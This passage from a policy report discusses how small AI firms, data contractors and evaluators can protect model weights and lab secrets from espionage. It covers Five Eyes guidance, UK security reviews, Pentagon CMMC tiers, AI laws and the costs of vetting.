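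| 6 | Screen the four people with access to the weights, then every new hire | Half a day each |

The total is 13 days, or about 3% of the company's staff time in one month.

Reporting comes second because it takes so little effort. In the earlier example of two engineers who heard from linked consultancies, a founder who kept a log would have seen two similar offers within two weeks. That would have been a good reason to call someone, even if the founder had not discovered that the firms' websites shared a server. In Australia, the founder could contact the security service, ASIO, whose online portal takes reports directly from people with no suitable security contact at work. Michael Casey, then head of the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, told The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that companies should introduce themselves to their local FBI office before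 they need its help.

The third step does the most to protect the weights. If an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing any one person's login in a year, the chance that at least one login with access to the weights is stolen is 18% if 20 people have access and 4% if four do. The step does less to protect the training method, because most of the engineers have to know it to do their jobs.

This company's incident plan should name the person who can cancel keys, a contact at the cloud provider and a contact at each energy company. Fireworks took three days to warn Uber after finding an intruder using its credentials. A company that already knows which customers' keys it holds, and whom to call, can warn them faster.

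The fifth step deals with investors who ask questions and then disappear. At a first meeting, the founder could show only a demonstration. Serious investors could then test the model remotely on their own data. An engineer would explain the method only after the founder had checked where the money came from and received a signed offer, and no investor would get the weights or the training code. Some honest investors might choose a more open startup, so the founder should settle these rules while the company can still afford to refuse a deal.

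Screening is last only because most of it can wait until the next hire. If the company is about to hire a remote engineer, screening should come first. Even if every check looks fine, the engineer should not get access to everything on the first day.

### The investors' version

NPSA and NCSC also wrote a booklet for investors, which rephrases much of the advice for companies as questions. For example, where the companies' booklet tells a founder to put someone on the board in charge of security, the investors' booklet suggests asking whether the board takes responsibility for security and discusses it. Investors can also ask whether the startup has listed its critical assets, screens all recruits and has tested an incident plan.

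The investors' booklet says more about a startup's other investors. It suggests checking whether any come from a country that Britain may see as hostile, and whether their involvement could block a later sale or funding round. This matters to investors because a startup that loses its technology or its government customers may be worth nothing.

The booklet also describes a case that is useful for training staff. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, approached aerospace employees under cover of an organisation that promoted science. According to the US indictment, one engineer received $3,500 plus expenses to speak at a Chinese university, and was then asked about the composite materials the engineer's employer used. A US jury convicted Xu in 2021. A startup engineer who had heard this story might recognise a similar invitation.

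Investors can press for security when a startup is most likely to listen. The US version suggests writing security requirements into the funding agreement. Casey said a few venture capital firms had agreed on common standards for the companies they fund, and that others in Silicon Valley were discussing changes to their term sheets, which set out the main conditions of an investment. He gave no names or numbers, so it is hard to tell how common this is.

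Pressure from investors has the same limit as a data contractor's own spending on security, because investors can lose only what they put in. So they have a strong reason to protect a startup's own secrets, but a much weaker one to protect a frontier lab's secrets.

### One set of principles, five versions

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service says in *Five Eyes intelligence partners launch shared security advice initiative for tech companies* (2024) that companies can benefit from "consistent advice" across the five countries. The principles are consistent, but the advice under them varies a lot.

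| Country | Main form | What is different about it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Booklets for companies and investors | An online action plan and part-funded security reviews |
| US | Guides for companies and investors | Names Chinese and Russian laws that give the state access to data; lists warning signs in staff, such as debt or unexplained wealth |
| New Zealand | A 33-page guide | Local cases, and advice on listing every component in a piece of software |
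| Australia | A two-page "placemat" | Very short, though other official guidance goes further |
| Canada | Short web pages for companies and investors | Also meant for researchers and universities |

*The spies guide to keeping secrets* (Wright, 2024) gives the lengths for Australia and New Zealand. A busy founder is more likely to finish two pages than 33, but two pages leave little room for instructions. Australia fills some of that gap with separate guidance, Secure Your Success, and its Department of Home Affairs refers technology companies to it.

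The Canadian version has the most serious gaps. Canada's page for companies and researchers covers the value of assets, due diligence on partners and reviewing security as a company grows. It omits four of the most useful steps for a small firm: putting someone in charge of security, screening recruits, making reporting routine and writing an incident plan. A Canadian founder would therefore do better to read the British or New Zealand guide. The Canadian page does give a 24-hour phone number for CSIS.

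Lexpert's *CSIS guidance aims to keep Western tech startups safe* reports that Canadian and US agencies published further advice in September 2025 for startups that enter international pitch competitions, where founders present their companies to possible backers. It recommends due diligence and data protection. The problem resembles that of investors who ask questions and leave, except that a founder may present to many strangers at once.

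### Britain's security reviews

Britain also pays for someone to visit. A Secure Innovation Security Review costs £3,000, of which the company pays £500 and the government £2,500. It is open to companies with fewer than 250 people in certain sectors, including AI. According to Innovate UK, which runs the scheme, a review works like this:

1. The company applies and, if it is accepted, chooses a reviewer from an approved list. Reviewers have a recognised security qualification and have passed a check on their knowledge of the scheme.
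2. The company completes some preparatory work based on the online action plan.
3. The reviewer visits in person and looks at six areas: governance, security culture, risk management, cyber security, suppliers and partners, and incident management.
4. The reviewer writes a confidential report with recommendations.
5. Six months later, the reviewer follows up to see what has improved.

The visit could help a small firm a great deal, because a reviewer can spot obvious problems that a founder might miss even after reading a booklet. For example, the reviewer might ask who can download the weights and get three different answers.

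But £3,000 pays only for advice. If the reviewer recommends new software or a part-time security manager, the company has to pay for them itself. The review does not include penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems. The company also gets no certificate, because nobody tests whether it carried out the recommendations. A startup can tell a frontier lab that it has had a review, but the lab learns little from this about how secure the startup is.

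The company also gets a £300 voucher towards Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic cyber security. It can show the certificate to customers, but the certificate covers common cyber attacks, not approaches to staff such as a recruiter offering an engineer $400 for a call.

The scheme is small. The government launched it in July 2025 with up to 500 places, and Business Wales listed the application deadline as 31 January 2026. The current round opened on 23 October 2026 with over 300 places and runs until 31 January 2027. Innovate UK plans to reach up to 1,000 organisations by 2029. That would cost the government £2.5 million in grants, enough to pay about ten security engineers for a year at the salaries OpenAI advertises.

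Britain had more than 5,800 AI companies in 2024, up 85% in two years, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025). The official series now runs to 2025, so the latest total is probably higher. AI companies will share the scheme's 1,000 places with companies in semiconductors, defence, life sciences and many other fields. If AI companies took a fifth of the places, the scheme would reach about 3% of the 2024 total by 2029. If they took all of them, it would reach about 17%.

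Low coverage would matter less if the right companies got the reviews, since most AI companies probably have nothing that a foreign intelligence service wants. But Innovate UK gives places to eligible companies in the order they apply. Suppose 60 of the 5,800 have something a spy would work hard to steal. If 200 AI companies get reviews and those 60 are no more likely than the rest to apply, about two of them will get one. Companies that know they are attractive targets may apply more often, which would raise that number. Officials could raise it much more by inviting the likeliest targets, since 60 reviews would take up less than a fifth of the current round.

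### Is there evidence that it works?

The main published result comes from a 2023 pilot of the reviews. According to the UK government, 98% of participants said afterwards that they knew enough to identify the security threats to their business, and 98% committed to further action. The trade association techUK puts the first result more cautiously, saying that 98% "reported feeling" they knew enough. It also reports that 89% thought the £500 was good value.

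These figures show that participants liked the reviews, but not whether they could spot a threat or took the action they had promised. A founder who has just spent a day with a friendly expert will probably feel better informed whether or not the advice was good.

There is also no reliable figure for what the companies knew before the reviews. The minister's claim in the same press release that 98% of businesses lack this knowledge is unlikely to be the baseline, because the reviews would then have raised the share who felt they knew enough from 2% to 98%. More likely, somebody reversed the pilot's result when drafting the quotation. The government has not published the share of participants who already felt confident, so the size of the gain is unknown. If that share was 70%, the gain would be 28 percentage points.

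Business West reports that participants in the full scheme felt they understood the risks better, and it quotes one company that praised its reviewer. But Business West too gives no figures for changes in behaviour or for security incidents.

No published evaluation of Secure Innovation appears to have measured either, in Britain or in the other four countries. NCSC reported that over 500 British companies had created an action plan by October 2024, but having a plan doesn't show that a company changed anything. Innovate UK collects reports, questionnaires and follow-up data, partly to "assess behavioural change", so it may already have some of the answers. An evaluation is clearly possible, because the UK government has published one of a related scheme, Cyber Essentials.

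The government could test whether the reviews help by choosing among eligible applicants by lottery, then comparing the companies that got a review with those that did not. Six months later, with the founders' permission, it could send staff in both groups a harmless imitation of a spy's job offer. If 20% of 300 unreviewed companies reported the offer to a security contact, and 35% of 300 reviewed ones did, the difference would be too large to be chance. Thefts are too rare and too easy to miss to be a good measure. If 1% of companies discovered a theft each year, a group of 300 would have about three, so even if the reviewed group had half as many, the difference could be luck.

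Until someone does this, the case for the guidance rests on its low cost. Suppose a theft would cost a company £1 million, and the company pays £3,000 for the review and £20,000 for the measures its reviewer recommends. The £23,000 is well spent if it lowers the chance of a theft by more than 2.3 percentage points. That seems achievable for a company that had shared passwords and no reporting channel, but less so for one that was already careful.

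The guidance may also protect individual companies without making the country safer. Casey, who led the American campaign, compared the advice to a burglar alarm, which will not stop an expert art thief but will "make the average thief look at the next house, not your house". This is displacement, and if the companies that follow the guidance are the ones that already cared about security, thieves may move to those that never read it. But the comparison fits criminals better than states, since a state with enough hackers can target both groups of companies.

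### Large remote workforces and access to models

Secure Innovation suits a startup with an office, a founder and a small permanent team, but it suits a data contractor much less well. The British booklet extends its screening advice to temporary and contract workers in a single line, and the US version suggests security training for contracted staff. Neither explains how to screen or train tens of thousands of people who work from home for a few weeks.

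If screening takes two hours per person, a 20-person startup needs 40 hours. A contractor with 30,000 remote experts needs 60,000 hours, or about 35 full-time staff for a year, and many of the experts will have left before the screening is finished. But the guidance allows companies to match the checks to the risk of each role, so a contractor could concentrate on the few people who see several labs' projects.

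The guidance also barely covers access to AI models. Its general rule, to limit critical assets to people who need them, works for a file of model weights. But it doesn't help a startup decide how many questions a customer may ask before the pattern looks like distillation, or whether an outside evaluator should get a version without safeguards. The guidance also doesn't mention that records of an AI agent's work may contain passwords, which is how the theft at Cursor spread. The British campaign dates from 2021, before most of these problems existed, and the 2024 versions kept its general approach.

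One piece of its basic advice could do harm if a company applied it too widely. The British booklet recommends keeping software up to date, and New Zealand's guide recommends automatic updates wherever possible. This is right for laptops and phones. But in the attack on LiteLLM, the newest version was malicious, and companies that had set their systems to stay on an older version were unaffected. New Zealand's advice to list software components would have been more useful, because a company with such a list could have checked within minutes whether it used LiteLLM and started changing its keys.

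## What else could protect smaller organisations, and at what cost?

A frontier lab decides what it tells its suppliers, so it can protect its secrets even if a supplier never reads any security guidance. The cheapest way to do this is to send suppliers less information.

The hypothetical accounting task sheet shows every accountant how many points each outcome is worth, but they don't need those numbers. They can record whether the model found the correct balance, reported the missing invoice or made up a figure, and the lab can add the scores on its own computers. The lab can also leave out the German version and the remark about the model finding answers. A thief would still learn that the lab is working on accounting, but not how heavily it penalises made-up figures. The drawback is that experts who don't know the reason for a rule may write worse tasks.

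The table applies the payoff formula to the unhardened contractor from the earlier example. The size of each effect is invented.

| What the lab does | Effect | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 10.5 |
| Sends less | Value falls from 30 to 15 | 4.5 |
| Splits the project equally among three contractors | Value at each falls from 30 to 10 | 2.5 from each, or 7.5 from all three |
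| Keeps the work on its own systems | Value falls to 10, chance of success from 0.4 to 0.2; chance of exposure rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Requires security checks at the contractor | Chance of success falls from 0.4 to 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Requires prompt breach notice and cancels access quickly | Value falls from 30 to 20 | 6.5 |

Splitting a project among three contractors is of limited use against an attacker who targets all of them. The attacker's expected gain before costs is still 12 (3 × 10 × 0.4), the same as from attacking one contractor that holds everything, and the chance that at least one contractor loses something rises from 40% to 78%.

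Splitting a project among contractors works much better if the pieces are worth little by themselves. If each third is worth only 3 until a thief has all of them, attacking one contractor is no longer worthwhile, and attacking all three has a payoff of about 0.4. So a lab should divide a project by type of information, for example by having one firm write the tasks and another grade the answers. If it gives three firms a third of the accounting tasks each, all three will get the same instruction sheet, and a thief could steal it from any of them.

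Of the measures in the table, keeping the work on the lab's own systems has the largest effect. Experts log in to a workspace that the lab runs, see one task at a time and can't download anything. A hacker with the contractor's administrator password would find names and pay records, but no task sheets. However, the lab would be letting thousands of strangers into one of its systems, so it would have to keep that system separate from its research network. Experts could also still photograph their screens.

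Prompt notice of a breach lets the lab cancel keys and replace a private test, although it can't undo the theft of a task sheet. Fireworks contacted Notion 27 days after first finding an intruder. A contract could require a warning within 24 hours, even if the supplier doesn't yet know what the intruder took. The lab can also make access end automatically, for example by having each key expire after a job so that a thief can't use it the next day.

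Limiting a cloud provider's access is harder, because the provider needs all of a model's weights to run it. A lab can encrypt the weights, keep control of the keys and use processors that decrypt data only while working on it. Fewer of the provider's staff could then copy the weights, though the lab would still depend on the security of the provider's hardware and buildings.

All this assumes the customer has bargaining power. A frontier lab can dictate terms to a small evaluator, but a startup that rents computers from a large cloud company usually has to accept the standard contract. A supplier with several large customers may receive a separate list of security demands from each one. A common standard would reduce the work of meeting them.

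### The Pentagon's rules for subcontractors

The US defence department has such a standard, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). A company's level depends mainly on the information it handles. The costs below are the department's estimates for a small firm.

| Level | Information | Requirements and checks | Estimated cost to a small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information that is not for public release | 15 requirements; the firm assesses itself every year | About $6,000 a year |
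| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information, such as some technical drawings | 110 requirements; the firm or an outside assessor checks them every three years | About $37,000 over three years for a self-assessment, or $105,000 with an outside assessor |
| 3 | Sensitive information that advanced state hackers are likely to want | 24 further requirements; government assessors check them | About $2.7 million to set up and $490,000 a year |

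The main contractor has to pass the duties down to its suppliers. If a contract requires an outside assessment at level 2, a machine shop that receives a sensitive drawing for one part needs that assessment too. If the main contractor can order the part without sending any sensitive information, level 1 is enough for the shop. The rules therefore give large companies a reason to share less sensitive information with their suppliers.

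For a 20-person firm, an outside assessment at level 2 costs about $1,700 per employee per year. The department's estimate for a larger company is $118,000, or about $20 per employee per year for a staff of 2,000. These figures leave out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because defence contractors that handle this information already had to meet them. A data contractor starting from scratch would have to pay to meet the requirements as well as for the assessment.

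CMMC covers the government's information, so it does not protect a frontier lab's grading rules, but labs could copy its system of levels. A contractor that sees one harmless project might need only basic protections, while one that receives lists of failures in a model's safeguards would need an outside assessment. The labs would have to agree on the levels, which could take a while. The department announced CMMC in 2019 and did not begin writing it into contracts until November 2025.

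### Which AI security laws reach suppliers?

Laws on frontier AI mostly stop at the developer.

| Law or code | Who has the security duties | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Unreleased model weights |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same companies, after amendments brought it close to California's law | Much the same |
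| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the EU presumes above 10²⁵ operations | The model and the physical infrastructure it runs on |

The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act imposes a security duty on developers of these models whether or not they sign the code. The duty has no revenue threshold, so it can apply to a startup that trains a very large model, while SB 53's security duties would not apply until the startup's revenue passed $500 million. Few university groups could afford to train models this large. The RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it, also excluded accredited universities doing academic research, and the AI Act does not cover models built solely for scientific research.

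None of the three imposes a security duty on a data contractor, outside evaluator or cloud company just because it works for a lab. But they can affect suppliers indirectly, through the lab. The EU code, for example, calls for background checks on contractors who could get access to unreleased weights, and for outside evaluators to have suitable information security.

These rules also focus on the model, while a data contractor mostly has know-how. Privacy laws apply to small firms, but they protect personal data. If hackers take passports and grading rules from the same contractor, the law will generally require the contractor to tell the passport holders. Whether it must tell the lab about the grading rules usually depends on their contract.

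Federal action in 2026 has concentrated on developers too. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework for developers of "covered frontier models", according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). A bipartisan draft bill from about the same time would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The bill could therefore remove duties as well as add them.

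In September, large companies agreed with President Trump to adopt internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee read the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A thorough auditor would ask how these companies protect what they send to suppliers, but the accord is voluntary and no supplier of expert data or testing signed it.

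### A partnership that starts with a phone number

Under David Feith's proposal to Congress, the government would offer a small company a named contact, better information about threats and a voluntary security assessment when the company crossed the counterintelligence threshold. The government could also help the company deal with intrusions, disloyal staff and foreign investors. Obligations would come later, and only for companies that received classified information, sensitive contracts or other government access.

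A shared contact could also notice that ten startups had received odd messages from the same fake consultancy, and warn them all. This is the best argument for the proposal, because better security inside any one startup would not achieve this.

It depends on founders calling and getting a useful response. Feith accepts that the government has to make the relationship valuable. A founder may worry that an FBI agent will ask about visas or customers, or that investors will hear of the call and assume the worst. If the agent takes the report and never replies, the founder probably won't call again.

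Feith proposes a separate deal for frontier labs. The government would give them classified warnings and help with investigations and vetting. In return, the labs would meet serious standards, including for the security of third parties. This deal could matter more to data contractors and evaluators than the offer to startups.

The US already has something similar for quantum computing. In June 2026, the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* ordered the FBI to propose staffing for a larger counterintelligence team that shares threat information with companies and universities. Other agencies must coordinate their outreach on quantum security with that team. In July, DiMolfetta reported that AI had no equivalent framework.

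*Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, gave four senior officials 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint security exercises and help with vetting staff, which a small firm could hardly get elsewhere. The memorandum includes data-labelling systems in the AI technology stack, so officials could reasonably extend the partnerships to data contractors. But the partnerships are meant to secure the "most cutting-edge" technology, and officials with limited time will probably start with the frontier labs. The partnership clause doesn't mention universities.

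The biggest change since July is in leadership. On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force that will reach out to AI companies and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton also took over the White House's wider AI portfolio. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center is part of Clayton's office, so he is now responsible for both AI policy and counterintelligence.

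That could make an AI counterintelligence team easier to set up, but none appears to have been announced. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the task force also does not include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies defend their computers.

The Center may have less capacity to help than it did when it issued its advice to startups. In September 2025, officials expected severe cuts to its budget, according to Government Executive's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers*. They also said that some foreign intelligence partners had stopped sharing information because they did not know whom to call. Founders would probably have the same difficulty. However, most of the sources were anonymous and some had left government, and ODNI still lists outreach to companies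 and universities among the Center's tasks.

### Whom a small firm can call today

| Problem | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| A suspicious recruiter, investor or job applicant | The local FBI field office | MI5, through its public contact form |
| A break-in to computers | The FBI or CISA | The National Cyber Security Centre; Report Fraud or the police for a crime |
| A doubtful research partner | The university's research-security office, then the FBI | The government's Research Collaboration Advice Team |

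A firm that holds a customer's material should also call the customer, preferably on the same day, because only the customer can cancel some of the keys.

American firms may also be able to turn to state-run fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. Some of these centres have moved from counterterrorism into counterintelligence, and Legis1 reports that their national association recently created a counterintelligence subcommittee. The Northern California centre would be well placed to hear from AI startups. But local counterintelligence has its own dangers. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, argues that a Florida bill to create a state counterintelligence unit could be used to suppress protected speech.

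Companies could also share warnings with each other. An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, collects reports from members of an industry, compares them and warns the other members. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI ISAC. In February 2026 a CISA official described its status as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). There is no public sign that it has opened since.

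Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that in July the administration announced a group in which AI developers and essential services would share information about software flaws. This would help against attacks like the one on LiteLLM but not against fake consultancies. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's existing centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using current centres instead. It has an obvious interest in that answer, but a working centre that adds AI firms this year may be more useful than a special one still under discussion.

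Legal uncertainty gives companies another reason to keep quiet. A 2015 US law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. Congress let it lapse in September 2025 and then applied short-term fixes, according to FDD's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026). By November 2026 it was close to expiring again, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). A new federal council for sharing threat information also lacks the legal protection that its predecessor gave members (Health-ISAC, *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*). Large labs can ask their lawyers what they may share, but small firms are more likely to say nothing, even though calling the FBI about a strange job offer carries little legal risk.

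### The costs of tighter security

Strict rules can push small firms out of the market. Suppose every lab required its data contractors to have a $105,000 assessment. The cost would be negligible for a contractor with $500 million in revenue, but one with $1 million would spend 3.5% of its revenue on it each year, before buying any new protection. If small contractors left the market, the labs would all depend on a few large ones, which would be more attractive targets because each would hold several labs' secrets. Those contractors would need much better security just to keep the risk from rising.

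Labs can avoid some of this by matching the rules to how sensitive the information is and paying for the assessment. Having contractors work on the lab's own systems also helps, because a small contractor that never stores the lab's files has much less to protect.

Monitoring intrudes on staff and can create something new to steal, such as the identity documents that Lapsus$ claimed to have taken from Mercor. A contractor could verify a passport, record that the person passed and delete the copy. It could also log which files each person opens, which is more useful for spotting a thief than constant screenshots and reveals less about their private life. Some monitoring would still be unpleasant for people who have done nothing wrong, and contractors should tell them about it before they accept the work.

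Vetting can easily turn into a ban by nationality, because a passport is much quicker to check than a person's conduct. The China Initiative showed how much harm suspicion of one group can do. Employers can also break the law this way. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle US claims that its export-control checks discriminated against some lawful immigrants.

Even a fair check will mostly flag innocent people when spies are rare. Suppose 30 of a contractor's 30,000 experts work for a foreign intelligence service, and a check catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would flag 24 spies and about 600 innocent people. If the contractor dismissed everyone flagged, about 96% of those dismissed would be innocent. It would do better to move them to less sensitive projects while someone investigated, and to let them explain. Explaining is harder if the warning comes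 from an intelligence agency that won't give its reasons.

Restricting access to models can harm the public, because an evaluator that can't examine a model properly may miss a dangerous ability. A lab that doesn't want to be examined can also use security as an excuse, and outsiders can't easily rule that out. One compromise is for evaluators to work in a secure room at the lab, on a version of the model without safeguards. The weights stay with the lab, but the evaluators have to travel, and they may not want to put a secret test on the lab's computers. A government could pay for secure facilities that several evaluators share, though that would put more secrets in one building.

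Certificates can be very weak evidence of good security. The allegations against Delve, the compliance company in one of the Mercor lawsuits, are an extreme example, but honest firms also overrate themselves. The US defence department used to rely largely on contractors' word that they met its security requirements. In 2019 its inspector general found that they did not consistently meet them, which is one reason CMMC uses outside assessors. The assessed company still chooses and pays the assessor, so an assessor with a reputation for strictness may lose business.

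A lab could test its suppliers as well as read their certificates. Dragos found three breached AI providers by planting fake passwords in its prompts. A lab could similarly put a working key to an empty account in a data contractor's task sheet that only five people should open, then watch whether anyone uses it. It could also give each contractor slightly different wording, so that it could trace a leaked copy. The key would not reveal a spy who only reads the sheet, but the test would cost little and catch some thieves that an annual assessment would miss.
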